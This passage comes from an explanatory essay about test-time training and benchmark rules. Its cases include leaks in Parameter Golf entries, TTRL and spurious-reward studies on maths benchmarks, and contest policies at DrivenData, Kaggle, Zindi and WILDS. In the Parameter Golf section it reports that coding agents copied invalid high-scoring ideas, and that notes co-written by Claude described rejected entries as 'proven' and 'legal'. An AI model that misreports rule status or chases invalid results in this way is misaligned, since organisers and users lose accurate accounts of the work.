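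The program still had a leak, because it saved time by handling 32 overlapping windows at once and fitting a single correction for all of them. Each window started 64 tokens after the one before, so the program treated the tokens that one window was scoring as "already scored" context for the next. It therefore trained the shared correction on tokens that the earlier window was still predicting. The token-change test presumably missed this because it looked at one window at a time. When resouer withdrew the entry, they also said that using a separate correction for each window eliminates most of the gain.

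Logs that a participant called yuyeon attached to #1350 give the best comparison of the two versions. On a weak model, which scored 1.30 after training on a single GPU, standard SLOT improved the score by 0.397 and causal SLOT by 0.035, about 9% as much. An earlier causal version with a different optimiser had made the score worse by 0.009. yuyeon hoped that a stronger model would gain 0.06 to 0.08, but based this on the figure from #1350, before the leak in #1350 was known. In a later note, resouer put the gain from another entrant's causal version, on a much stronger model, at 0.013, close to what McClendon got from ordinary score-first training.

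The organisers were slower to rule on SLOT than on second passes. Participants opened Issue #1336 to ask whether even the causal version was legal. On 11 April, MatoTeziTanka was still recommending that at least six standard SLOT entries be put on hold until an organiser answered.

### Reviewing 2,000 submissions

Anyone challenging an entry had to do so on the entry's GitHub page, according to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, which reproduces the contest's questions and answers. A new record also had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with enough runs to show that the difference wasn't luck. This rule excluded chance improvements but didn't catch leaks, which produce large and very consistent gains. Sarimsaljook could truthfully say that #573's improvement was 24 times the minimum.

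On some days the organisers received hundreds of submissions, too many to read, so OpenAI built a monitoring program on its coding agent Codex to flag suspicious ones for human review. In its account of the contest, the company says that when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other entrants' coding agents sometimes copied the invalid idea and kept pursuing it.

Some notes on GitHub described entries as legal after they had been ruled out. On 28 March, after valerio-oai had rejected #880, newjordan added the phrase cache from #880 to another project with a note, co-written by Anthropic's Claude, that called the technique "proven" and "legal". On 8 April, another note co-written by Claude, on the page of minh-stakc's entry, listed #642 among the "top legal open" submissions, two weeks after valerio-oai had closed it. An agent that searches for the lowest scores will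 find invalid entries first, and the ruling against an entry is often a single comment further down its page.

Participants also used AI to enforce the rules. ClassicLarry exposed the fault in #1350 with one prompt to a coding agent. MatoTeziTanka wrote a program that sorted submissions by patterns in their code and drafted a public review of each from a template. The patterns were based on about 65 submissions that MatoTeziTanka had reviewed by hand. The reviews explained the rules clearly and invited corrections. But on 11 April the program's review of #1229 recommended the causal method of #1350 as the safe alternative, while its review of #1350 advised the organisers to close that entry. Six days earlier, resouer had withdrawn #1350 over two separate leaks.

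## Mathematics benchmarks: reinforcement learning on questions without answers

The answers to a mathematics benchmark stay hidden until grading, whereas in Parameter Golf the evaluation text eventually supplied every answer. The questions also usually come without demonstration pairs, so the methods used on ARC have nothing to train on. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own answers, using a vote among them in place of the hidden ones.

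### Learning from a vote

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and a gradient step makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it doesn't. TTRL uses the model's most common answer in place of the correct one:

1. Sample 64 solutions to a test question $x_j$, with enough randomness that they differ.
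2. Take the most frequent final answer as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the hidden label $y_j$.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer equals the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the weights on 32 of the solutions, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
5. Do the same for the other questions, then go through them all again with new samples and new votes.

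Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the model samples ten solutions. The last column compares the rewards with those the true label would have given.

| The ten answers | Winner of the vote | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 42 six times, 36 twice, 40, 48 | 42 | 10 of 10 |
| 36 four times, 42 three times, 40, 45, 48 | 36 | 3 of 10 |
| 36 twice, 42 once, seven other wrong answers | 36 | 7 of 10 |

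In the first row, training works exactly as it would with the answer key. In the second row, the update makes the four solutions ending in 36 more likely and the three correct ones less likely.

A follow-up that shares some of TTRL's researchers, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, works out where this leads. If $p$ is the probability of the winning answer, an update carried all the way to its optimum would change it to

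$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the old weights. Say $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2. In the first row, the probability of 42 rises from 60% to 75% and then 86%. In the second row, 36 rises from 40% to 57% and then 73%, while the correct answer falls from 30% to 21% and then 14%. Real updates go only part of the way. But if the winner of the vote never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving the first winner every time, right or wrong. Tent made image classifiers more confident in much the same way, with the same risk.

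Taking more samples doesn't fix the majority vote when the model gives a wrong answer most often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from sampling error, which shrinks exponentially with more samples. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote of 11 samples is right about 25% of the time and a vote of 65 only about 5%. The model can't detect the problem without outside help, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. According to Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the winning answer only under strict conditions, and uses the samples to mark some other answers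 as probably wrong.

Zuo and colleagues argue that TTRL can work even when many votes are wrong. When wrong answers are scattered, as in the third row, most of them differ from the wrong answer that won the vote and correctly get 0, which they call a "lucky hit". On the AIME 2024 benchmark, one model's first votes were right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. But that model answered correctly only about 13% of the time, so giving every solution 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

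### Results on AIME 2024

AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and the 2024 benchmark has 30 questions. Zuo and colleagues trained each model on those questions for 80 passes, or 153,600 sampled solutions, and then tested it on the same questions. The scores below are the average accuracy of 16 sampled solutions per question, or 4 for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which writes much longer solutions. All of these models are small and far behind the systems of late 2026.

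| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (without long reasoning) | 26.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% | 0% |

A model's average score over random samples can rise just because its answers become more consistent. Zuo and colleagues also tested some models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed solution per question. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 6 of the 30 questions both before and after training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 5 to 13, which greater consistency alone can't easily explain.

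The results on other benchmarks were mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Practising on the questions in the report

The obvious objection is that the model trains on every test question before giving its final answers, and no questions are held out. The permitted information $I_j$ includes all the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so this is joint adaptation. The frozen model in the "before" column answers one question at a time, without training on any of them. Some prize contests forbid training on pseudo-labels for similar reasons.

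The comparison with other trained models has the same flaw. Zuo and colleagues compared TTRL with models trained on between 1,400 and 3.1 million labelled examples, but whose training did not include the test questions. TTRL scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, matching the best of these models. The researchers concede in an appendix that the difference in set-up "makes the comparison seem unfair".

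"TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" defends the method mainly on the grounds that it uses no labels and that its purpose is to adapt to unlabelled questions. The paper also reports a run that would be cheating if used for a benchmark score, reinforcement learning on MATH-500 with the correct answers, which it labels "leakage". TTRL's accuracy curve came close to that run's. This is a striking result for the method, but it also means that hiding the labels isn't enough to make the score an ordinary test result.

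A fairer baseline is the frozen model's own majority vote, since TTRL trains on the same guesses. Zuo and colleagues report that on every benchmark they checked, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on single answers was higher than the frozen model's accuracy when voting over 64 answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, another competition benchmark, the margin was more than 20 points. If training had only taught the model to repeat the winner of the first vote on each question, its accuracy would not have exceeded that vote's. The majority answer must therefore have changed on some questions, probably because training on one question helped with others.

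Gains on questions outside the training set are more direct evidence, because they can't come from rehearsing answers to those questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others, it improved on all of them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 also became more accurate on AIME 2024. *TTRV*, a version for models that handle images, reports gains of up to 5.5% on recognition tasks after adapting to a single unlabelled test example.

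In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues still warn that training on a fixed set of questions risks overfitting to the questions' wording, and they generate new variants during training. In principle, the size of this effect is easy to measure. A researcher could train on half of a benchmark, report scores for each half, and repeat with the halves swapped. The difference in scores between the trained and untrained halves would be the benefit of training on the test questions themselves. Dubey made a similar comparison between training on test texts and training on other texts of the same kind.

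He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 questions for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong, rewarding it for matching that answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose, which makes the transfer harder to interpret, because the gains can't have come from learning correct answers to the training questions. In another experiment, they trained on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. Greedy decoding changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its existing answer.

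When the model trained on about 17,000 questions, its accuracy rose and then fell, even as its votes became more unanimous. In a comparison of training set sizes, the model stayed stable with 128 questions or fewer and deteriorated with 512 or more. He et al. conclude that the method is safe to use for test-time training on a small benchmark. This eases concern about the model's stability but doesn't settle the complaint that there is no held-out set.

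### Random and wrong rewards

If wrong votes can help, the votes may not matter much. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems separate from the test questions and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 |
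|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The majority answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. TTRL gained 36.7 points on MATH-500 by training on the test questions, while training on majority votes for other questions (second row) gained 27.1. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that most of TTRL's improvement on this benchmark didn't require the test questions.

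In their summary of the revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a detail of GRPO, the training algorithm that TTRL also uses. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect. Over many random updates, the most likely tokens become even more likely, which strengthens whatever the model already tended to do.

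Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% without. Training with the spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models lacked this useful tendency and mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards, or got worse. When Shao and colleagues reran TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the rest. Zuo and colleagues got better results with other families, for instance raising Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Different settings may explain the disagreement, since Zuo and colleagues say that the wrong sampling temperature or number of passes can make TTRL fail.

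Another explanation is that the untrained models scored lower than they should have. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu critiqued seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most of them, including "Spurious Rewards", reported much lower starting scores than the models' developers or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings or more careful extraction of the answers could have produced the same gains without training.

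The TTRL results hint at this problem. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Before training, the model was probably not stopping properly, so some of the gain may come from learning to stop and state an answer, which is useful but isn't an improvement in mathematics.

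### Remembered answers

Training could also strengthen a less legitimate habit, recalling memorized answers. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the model's earlier training data (contamination), the model may have partly memorized them, and a vote among 64 attempts is a good way to recover a partly memorized answer. In that case, the starting weights $\theta_0$ would already contain information about the labels, even though no label enters $I_j$ during the test.

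*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such memories by giving models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. The table shows how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

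Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of them correctly. On LiveMathBench, which was too new to be in its training data, it answered 2% correctly. Reasoning ability seems unlikely to explain this difference.

Wu and colleagues tested whether spurious rewards depend on such memories by using long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on another 300, once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step expressions. Rewarding accuracy steadily improved the model until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and did not reliably improve it, and rewarding inaccuracy quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards succeed on MATH-500 because of contamination rather than mathematical strength.

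The memory test is convincing, but the arithmetic experiment proves less than claimed. Evaluating a long expression depends less than solving a competition problem on the skills that spurious rewards might strengthen, such as choosing a good approach. The experiment also didn't include TTRL's majority vote. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards with training data that doesn't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and describes their effect mainly as a change in how varied the model's output is. However, even if the training questions are new to the model, it may still have memorized the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's layers to find those that switch it from reasoning to recall. For some of its tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what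 the paper sets out to show.

Shao and colleagues' results on newer questions support the same conclusion as the memory test. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong labels each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the substitutes for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct answers clearly helped more.

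This makes TTRL's transfer results weaker evidence than they first appear. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having memorised parts of all three mathematics benchmarks, so training on one might only improve its recall of the others. Comparing scores before and after training doesn't rule this out, because the training itself may make the model more likely to reproduce what it had memorised. Still, contamination can't easily explain why Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, since it could complete so few of the questions.

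Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on uncontaminated benchmarks and on several families of models, and Shao and colleagues also ask for more varied models. Chandak and colleagues want researchers to release the trained weights and the individual answers behind each score. These steps would help, but a TTRL score on a new exam would still need a note saying that the model was trained on that exam's questions.

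### Problems that a program can check

An AIME score is meant to estimate how well a model solves competition problems in general, and nobody needs the 30 answers themselves. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* instead trains a language model on one open research problem at a time, where the goal is to find the answer. A program scores every attempt.

One of the problems, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that, when each member of the second group is subtracted from each member of the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces four distinct differences. As $n$ grows, the smallest achievable count of the most common difference, divided by $n$, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown.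 Any valid construction proves an upper bound on this constant, and smaller upper bounds are better.

The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, writes code that generates a construction. A program checks that the construction is valid, calculates the bound it proves, and gives a higher reward for a lower bound. The model makes 512 attempts before each of 50 gradient steps, often starting from its best earlier constructions. A run costs about $500.

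Since only the best attempt counts, the training doesn't maximise the average reward. It maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ here controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose one model always earns 0.6, while another earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1 the tenth time. The second has a lower average, 0.55, but with $\beta = 10$ it scores about 7.8 to the first model's 6. This would be a poor way to train a model for an exam, where every answer counts.

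The paper compares each result with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model with frozen weights. The training run used the same number of attempts, so the comparison separates the effect of learning from the effect of trying many times.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Frozen model | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
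| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 processor (microseconds, lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

On Erdős's problem, the frozen model also beat the earlier record, achieving over a third of the trained model's improvement, so repeated attempts account for much of the gain. Training made a large difference on the other problems, although the trained model still fell short of the record on the second inequality.

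The model receives its score after every attempt and trains on it. This feedback would leak the answers in a benchmark with hidden labels, but these questions have no answer key. A construction proves its bound however the model found it, and anyone can check it by evaluating the formula. Contamination is also less of a worry, since a model that had memorised the old record would still have to beat it.

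However, the checking program can test less than the real goal requires. The contest behind the last row measures speed on a fixed set of input sizes and allows small numerical errors. Its organisers confirmed that the winning program's errors were within the allowed limits, but noted that it stores intermediate results at low precision, which could cause problems in full workloads.

A new record is also weak evidence of how the model would do on the next problem, and the weights that produced it are specialised for the current one. Showing that the method works more widely requires trying it on many problems and reporting the failures. The paper reports every problem attempted, including circle packing, where the method tied the best known results, and a second programming contest, where it didn't significantly beat the top human entry. But there were only about ten problems, all with scores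 that can improve in small steps. The closest thing to a held-out test is the matrix program, which the model tuned using only H100 timings. The program also beat the best human entries on three other kinds of processor, and on one of them, the A100, it took less than half the time.

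## Contests that forbid any learning from test inputs

TTRL would be against the standard rules of DrivenData, a company that runs data science contests with prizes. These rules require entrants to process each test item separately and forbid training on test inputs, even without the answers. The NICO challenge, an image-recognition contest, also barred fine-tuning at test time.

The fullest wording is in DrivenData's *About the project*, the page for a contest to score recordings of children doing spoken literacy exercises. A program may not use information from other test cases when it answers on one. Running the training code with different test data, or with none, should give the same weights. And the finished model must be able to handle new test data without retraining. If $T(D, X)$ stands for the weights that an entrant's code produces from training data $D$ and test inputs $X$, the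 second requirement is

$$T(D, X) = T(D, X') = T(D, \varnothing)$$

for any other set of test inputs $X'$.

The same requirement covers "fitted feature parameters", so it applies to preparing the data as well as to training a network. Suppose an entrant centres a measurement by subtracting its average, which is 10 in the training data and 14 in an equally large test set. The entrant may subtract 10, but subtracting the pooled average of 12 breaks the rule because that number depends on the test set.

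Staff were just as strict in their reply to hengcherkeng in *Are self-supervised or pseudo-label on test data allowed*, writing that training on the test set "is not allowed in any form". They gave pseudo-labelling, self-supervised learning, manual annotation and principal component analysis (PCA) as examples. PCA replaces many measurements with a few combinations that capture most of their variation. It uses no labels or gradient steps, but it derives the combinations from the data.

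It is less clear whether per-item adaptation is allowed. It uses nothing from other cases and always starts from the same weights, but it retrains the model on new data, so the phrase "in any form" probably rules it out.

The ban is a default that a contest can override. DrivenData uses the same clause in other contests, and its staff gave the same answer when jimking100 asked, in *Test Data Question*, about unsupervised and semi-supervised training.

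### "Technology has advanced very fast"

The best argument against the rule came up in a contest to estimate above-ground biomass from images. In *Is unsupervised/self-supervised learning of test images allowed?*, hengcherkeng wanted to use masked image modelling on the training and test images together. This method hides parts of each image and trains a network to fill them in. The hidden parts serve as the answers, as the rotation angle did for Sun and colleagues, so the test images need no labels.

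Staff quoted the rule and refused. hengcherkeng replied that pseudo-labelling, the rule's example, was different because it takes its training targets from a model's predictions, while self-supervised learning takes them from the images. hengcherkeng also argued that a network trained this way can run on new images without retraining, as the rule requires, and suggested that DrivenData might update its rules because the technique had become common practice. Another participant agreed that this wasn't the same as training with the true answers, and thought it shouldn't cause leakage if done properly. Both still accepted the decision and recommended self-supervised learning on the training images alone.

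hengcherkeng was right that such a network needs no retraining. It would still fail the requirement that the weights be the same whatever the test data, though the version of the rule that staff quoted didn't yet spell that out. Staff promised to consider the suggestion for future contests. The rules of the later literacy contest do settle the point, but against hengcherkeng: they name "unsupervised learning on the test set" as forbidden.

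Some entrants had already lost a lot of work to unclear rules in an earlier contest. In the thread *Pseudo labeling*, ngcferreira asked whether a model's own predictions on the test set could serve as training data. Staff first pointed to another thread and the dataset's licence, neither of which clearly covered the case. By the time they said no, a team that included the participant ironbar had trained on pseudo-labels for a month.

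### What pseudo-labels gained on Kaggle

Kaggle has awarded first place to entries that DrivenData would have rejected. Packt's *Pseudo-labeling*, part of a handbook for Kaggle contestants, describes pseudo-labeling as a way to get more training data by adding the test examples on which the model is confident, labeled with its predictions. It warns that this may make no difference, or may do harm if the predictions are poor.

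The winners of a contest to find underground salt deposits documented their gain unusually well. The entrants had 4,000 labelled seismic images and 18,000 unlabelled test images, and had to mark which pixels were salt. Babakhin, Sanakoyeu and Kitamura (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Segmentation of Salt Bodies in Seismic Images*, describe three rounds of training:

1. Train two kinds of network on the 4,000 labelled images, and average their predictions to label all 18,000 test images.
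2. Start again from the original weights, train on the pseudo-labelled test images, then fine-tune on the 4,000 true labels. Use the result to relabel the test images.
3. Repeat the second round with the new labels.

The table shows the scores on the roughly 12,000 test images used for the ranking. A score of 1 would mean a close enough match on every image, even at the strictest of ten thresholds.

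| Stage | Score | Place among 3,234 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (true labels only) | 0.8853 | 46th |
| Round 2 | 0.8919 | 10th |
| Round 3 | 0.8953 | 5th |
| Rounds 2 and 3 averaged | 0.8964 | 1st |

The total improvement was only 0.011, but the top entries were so close together that it made a difference of 45 places. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement. When Babakhin and colleagues trained one network for another 200 passes through the labelled images, its score rose by only 0.0011, while a round of pseudo-labelling raised it by 0.0064.

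A ban wouldn't necessarily have left the team in 46th place, since some of its rivals may have used pseudo-labels too. It's also unclear whether the test images themselves mattered, since another 18,000 images from the same source might have helped as much. The team had no such batch to compare.

### Hidden test images in a notebook

The salt contestants had the test images on their own computers and could train on them throughout the contest. In Kaggle's notebook contests, as in the ARC contest, only the submitted program receives the test data.

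In *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021) describe a contest they organised in which programs had to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training photographs came from Europe and North America, and the test photographs from Asia and Australia. All three winners used pseudo-labels, but had to do so "blindly", in the organisers' word. The submitted notebook had to label the hidden test images, fine-tune on a mixture of those and the training images, and predict again, with nobody there to correct a mistake.

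Test-time training also has to fit within a contest's time limit. BirdCLEF 2024, a Kaggle contest to identify 182 kinds of bird by their calls, allowed two hours without a graphics processor, which leaves little time for training. Its organisers instead supplied unlabelled recordings in advance, according to *【Kaggle】BirdCLEF2024 2nd place Solution explained* (2024).

Entrants' programs still read a test set that is hidden from the entrants themselves. A notebook that receives all the test images at once can learn from all of them before answering, as the wheat winners' notebooks did. DrivenData's literacy contest had a similar format. Its *Problem description* asks for a program that reads the test recordings and writes out its predictions. Only the rule stopped a program from learning from the recordings as a group.

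### Are the reasons for a ban good ones?

DrivenData staff told hengcherkeng that the rules were meant to "mitigate the potential for overfitting". Training a model to fill in hidden parts of test images uses no labels, so the model can't overfit to the answers in the usual sense. Dubey found that a test's own texts helped about as much as similar texts, which also counts against this reason. If the same is true of images, the score is still a fair estimate of how the model would do on more images of that kind.

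A better reason is that in ordinary use, new cases often arrive one at a time. A teacher who records one child needs that recording scored without waiting for a thousand others. In the forum discussion *Pseudo Labeling in Keras*, one participant says of contests in general that the sponsor wants a model for the real world, "where there are no pseudo-labels". But this depends on the sponsor. A company looking for salt may have thousands of images from one survey before it needs any answers, and it could pseudo-label them as the contest winners did. Even the teacher's software could learn from recordings it had already scored. So one-at-a-time use is a reason to forbid learning from later cases but not from earlier ones, and the ban covers both.

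The ban also protects a sponsor from a model that works on one batch but not the next. The wheat contest gives some evidence of this risk. David and colleagues tested the second-placed entry, which did best when they weighted each test source equally, on photographs from new places and conditions. It beat a standard older detector by 0.05 on average, but was better on only 16 of 27 sets. They mainly blame the contest's design, which used four test sources and let the largest dominate the score. They didn't measure how much pseudo-labelling contributed, so the result suggests a general risk of tuning to a small test.

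Pseudo-labels can also hide hand labelling. Entrants who have the test images can pay people to label them, train on those labels and say that a model produced them. One participant in ngcferreira's discussion joked about using outsourced annotators this way. Organisers couldn't easily detect this from the finished weights. They could catch it by asking for the code that generated the pseudo-labels and running everything from the beginning, but that takes time. A hidden test set prevents it because entrants never have the images to label.

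That leaves ease of checking, which seems to me the strongest reason in practice.

DrivenData can rerun a winner's training code without the test data and check whether it produces the same model. This resembles the token-change test that exposed SLOT in Parameter Golf. Random seeds and rounding on graphics processors can change the weights slightly, so it may be easier to compare the two models' scores. If a contest allows some learning from test inputs, its organisers have to read the code and decide whether the learning it does is allowed, which can take a lot of work, as it did in Parameter Golf.

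These reasons apply only weakly to per-item adaptation, which works on a single case, carries nothing over to the next batch and needs no file of labels. Organisers can check that a program handles each item independently by running it on one item alone, then again among the others, and comparing the answers. A rule that required only independent processing would prevent a model from sharing information between test images but still allow it to train on each image separately.

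### The Zindi telecom contest

Entrants in a 2025–2026 contest on the African platform Zindi disagreed about whether learning from test inputs was banned. Under the rules in Zindi's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge by ITU* (2025), entrants fine-tuned one or more of three Qwen language models to diagnose faults in telephone networks, for prizes from a €35,000 fund. They submitted answers, not programs, so they needed the test questions. Zindi released some at the start, on 28 November, and the rest on 19 January, two weeks before the deadline. It said this would ensure "fair generalisation testing", but two weeks is plenty of time to fine-tune a model on the new questions.

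The written rules had no clause about training on test questions, but they let Zindi disqualify entries that used data leaks or violated the spirit of the contest. On 29 January, someone asked in *Fine-tuning on test data* (2026) whether this was allowed. A reply the next day said no, and that entrants shouldn't use the questions to create synthetic training data either. In *Evaluation Fairness* (2026), a participant asked how the organisers would detect such training. The reply was that the organisers knew of the concern and would "try to check".

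As the contest closed, participants in *Some top leaderboard participants just joined Zindi less than 1 week* (2026) discussed their own ways to detect training on test data. One suggested comparing a model's accuracy on the familiar types of question with its accuracy on the types that first appeared in January. Equal accuracy would suggest that the model had trained on the new ones. Another objected that entrants were allowed to create new questions from the training data, so a model that hadn't trained on the test data might also do equally well on both. A third asked why training on test data counted as cheating and whether the host had ever forbidden it. The rule existed only as a reply in an earlier forum discussion, which this participant had missed.

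On 3 February, Mohamed_abdelrazik (2026) complained in *Fair and equal opportunity to all* that the organisers had prohibited the practice during the contest and then declared it acceptable after the contest ended. Nobody replied. The complaint is the only evidence for this claim, as the organisers' announcements don't confirm it. In *Submission process for the last phase*, posted the day before the complaint, AntonioDeDomenico (2026) asked for code, models and reports but didn't mention test data. The final statement doesn't mention a change of rule either.

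The organisers did change how they chose the winners. The original rules based the ranking solely on the hidden half of the leaderboard, whose questions every entrant had. At the suggestion of many participants, the organisers also ran the models on a private dataset that Zindi had never used, and considered both results. meganomaly (2026), in *Evaluation Complete*, announced the winners on 18 February, and an organiser posted the scores underneath:

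| Model | Team | Reproduced leaderboard score | New private dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Greenpark (winner) | 90.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Netis | 89.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | islab_snu (winner) | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tele-LLM | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gopher (winner) | 79.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TD | 89.6% | 12% |

Every score fell by at least 36 points, which shows that the leaderboard was a poor guide to performance on other data. The drop doesn't prove that anyone had trained on the test questions, because the new data may have been harder or less familiar. In two of the three tracks, the winner had the lower leaderboard score. In the University of Minnesota's *UMN Students Earn First Place in Global AI Telco Troubleshooting Competition* (2026), a member of the gopher team said that their solution had done well on the private data "somehow, surprisingly".

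The new dataset also made the dispute less important. Entrants who had trained on the old questions had more practice than those who had obeyed the forum reply, but they didn't have the answers to the new questions. Some unfairness remained because the old questions still counted towards the result.

Zindi does not ban learning from test inputs in all its contests. In a May 2026 forum reply, *Rule Clarification on Climate Data & Pseudo-Labeling*, its staff allowed pseudo-labelling of the test set in a biodiversity contest, provided that the predictions came from models that followed the other rules.

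### Separate unlabelled data in WILDS

Organisers can let entrants learn from unlabelled data without letting them learn from the test items. The WILDS benchmark tests whether models still work in new places or on new groups, such as at a hospital that supplied no labelled training data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets. Some come from the same places as the test items, but none are test items. In the tumour-detection dataset, for example, entrants can train on about 600,000 unlabelled images from the test hospital, and their models are then tested on different images from that hospital.

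WILDS's *Get started* lists a "test" set and a separate "test_unlabeled" set, which is easily mistaken for the test set with its labels removed. Entrants may train on "test_unlabeled", but when they report a score they must state which unlabelled data they used.

MillionTrees, a tree-detection benchmark that follows the WILDS format, forbids all entries from using the test set "in any form" for training or for choosing a model. Under its *Submissions* rules, standard entries may use only the official training and validation data, and they may not use batch statistics during evaluation, "to avoid unintended adaptation". Non-standard entries may use other unlabelled data, and the leaderboard marks them as different.

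This arrangement would have given hengcherkeng most of what they wanted, since a network could learn what the new images look like before the test. It also gives every entrant the same unlabelled data and scores each model on images it has never processed. The drawback is that someone has to collect a second batch, which is easy with satellite photographs but hard with hand-made puzzles. Sagawa and colleagues left out two datasets, and they give a different reason for one of them. Its task is to complete computer code, which supplies its own labels, as any text does in language modelling.

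Many of the methods that Sagawa and colleagues tried for learning from unlabelled data did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data. The only clear successes were on tumour images and satellite photographs. Further training on unlabelled text didn't help on the text datasets, although it had helped in Dubey's experiments.

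## Contests that forbid or limit earlier training

A ban on learning from test inputs doesn't make entrants equal when the test begins. One system can have had far more practice than another, including practice on artificial items made to resemble the test. This practice changes the starting weights $\theta_0$ but not the permitted information $I_j$, so organisers who object to it need a different kind of rule.

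### The dispute over o3

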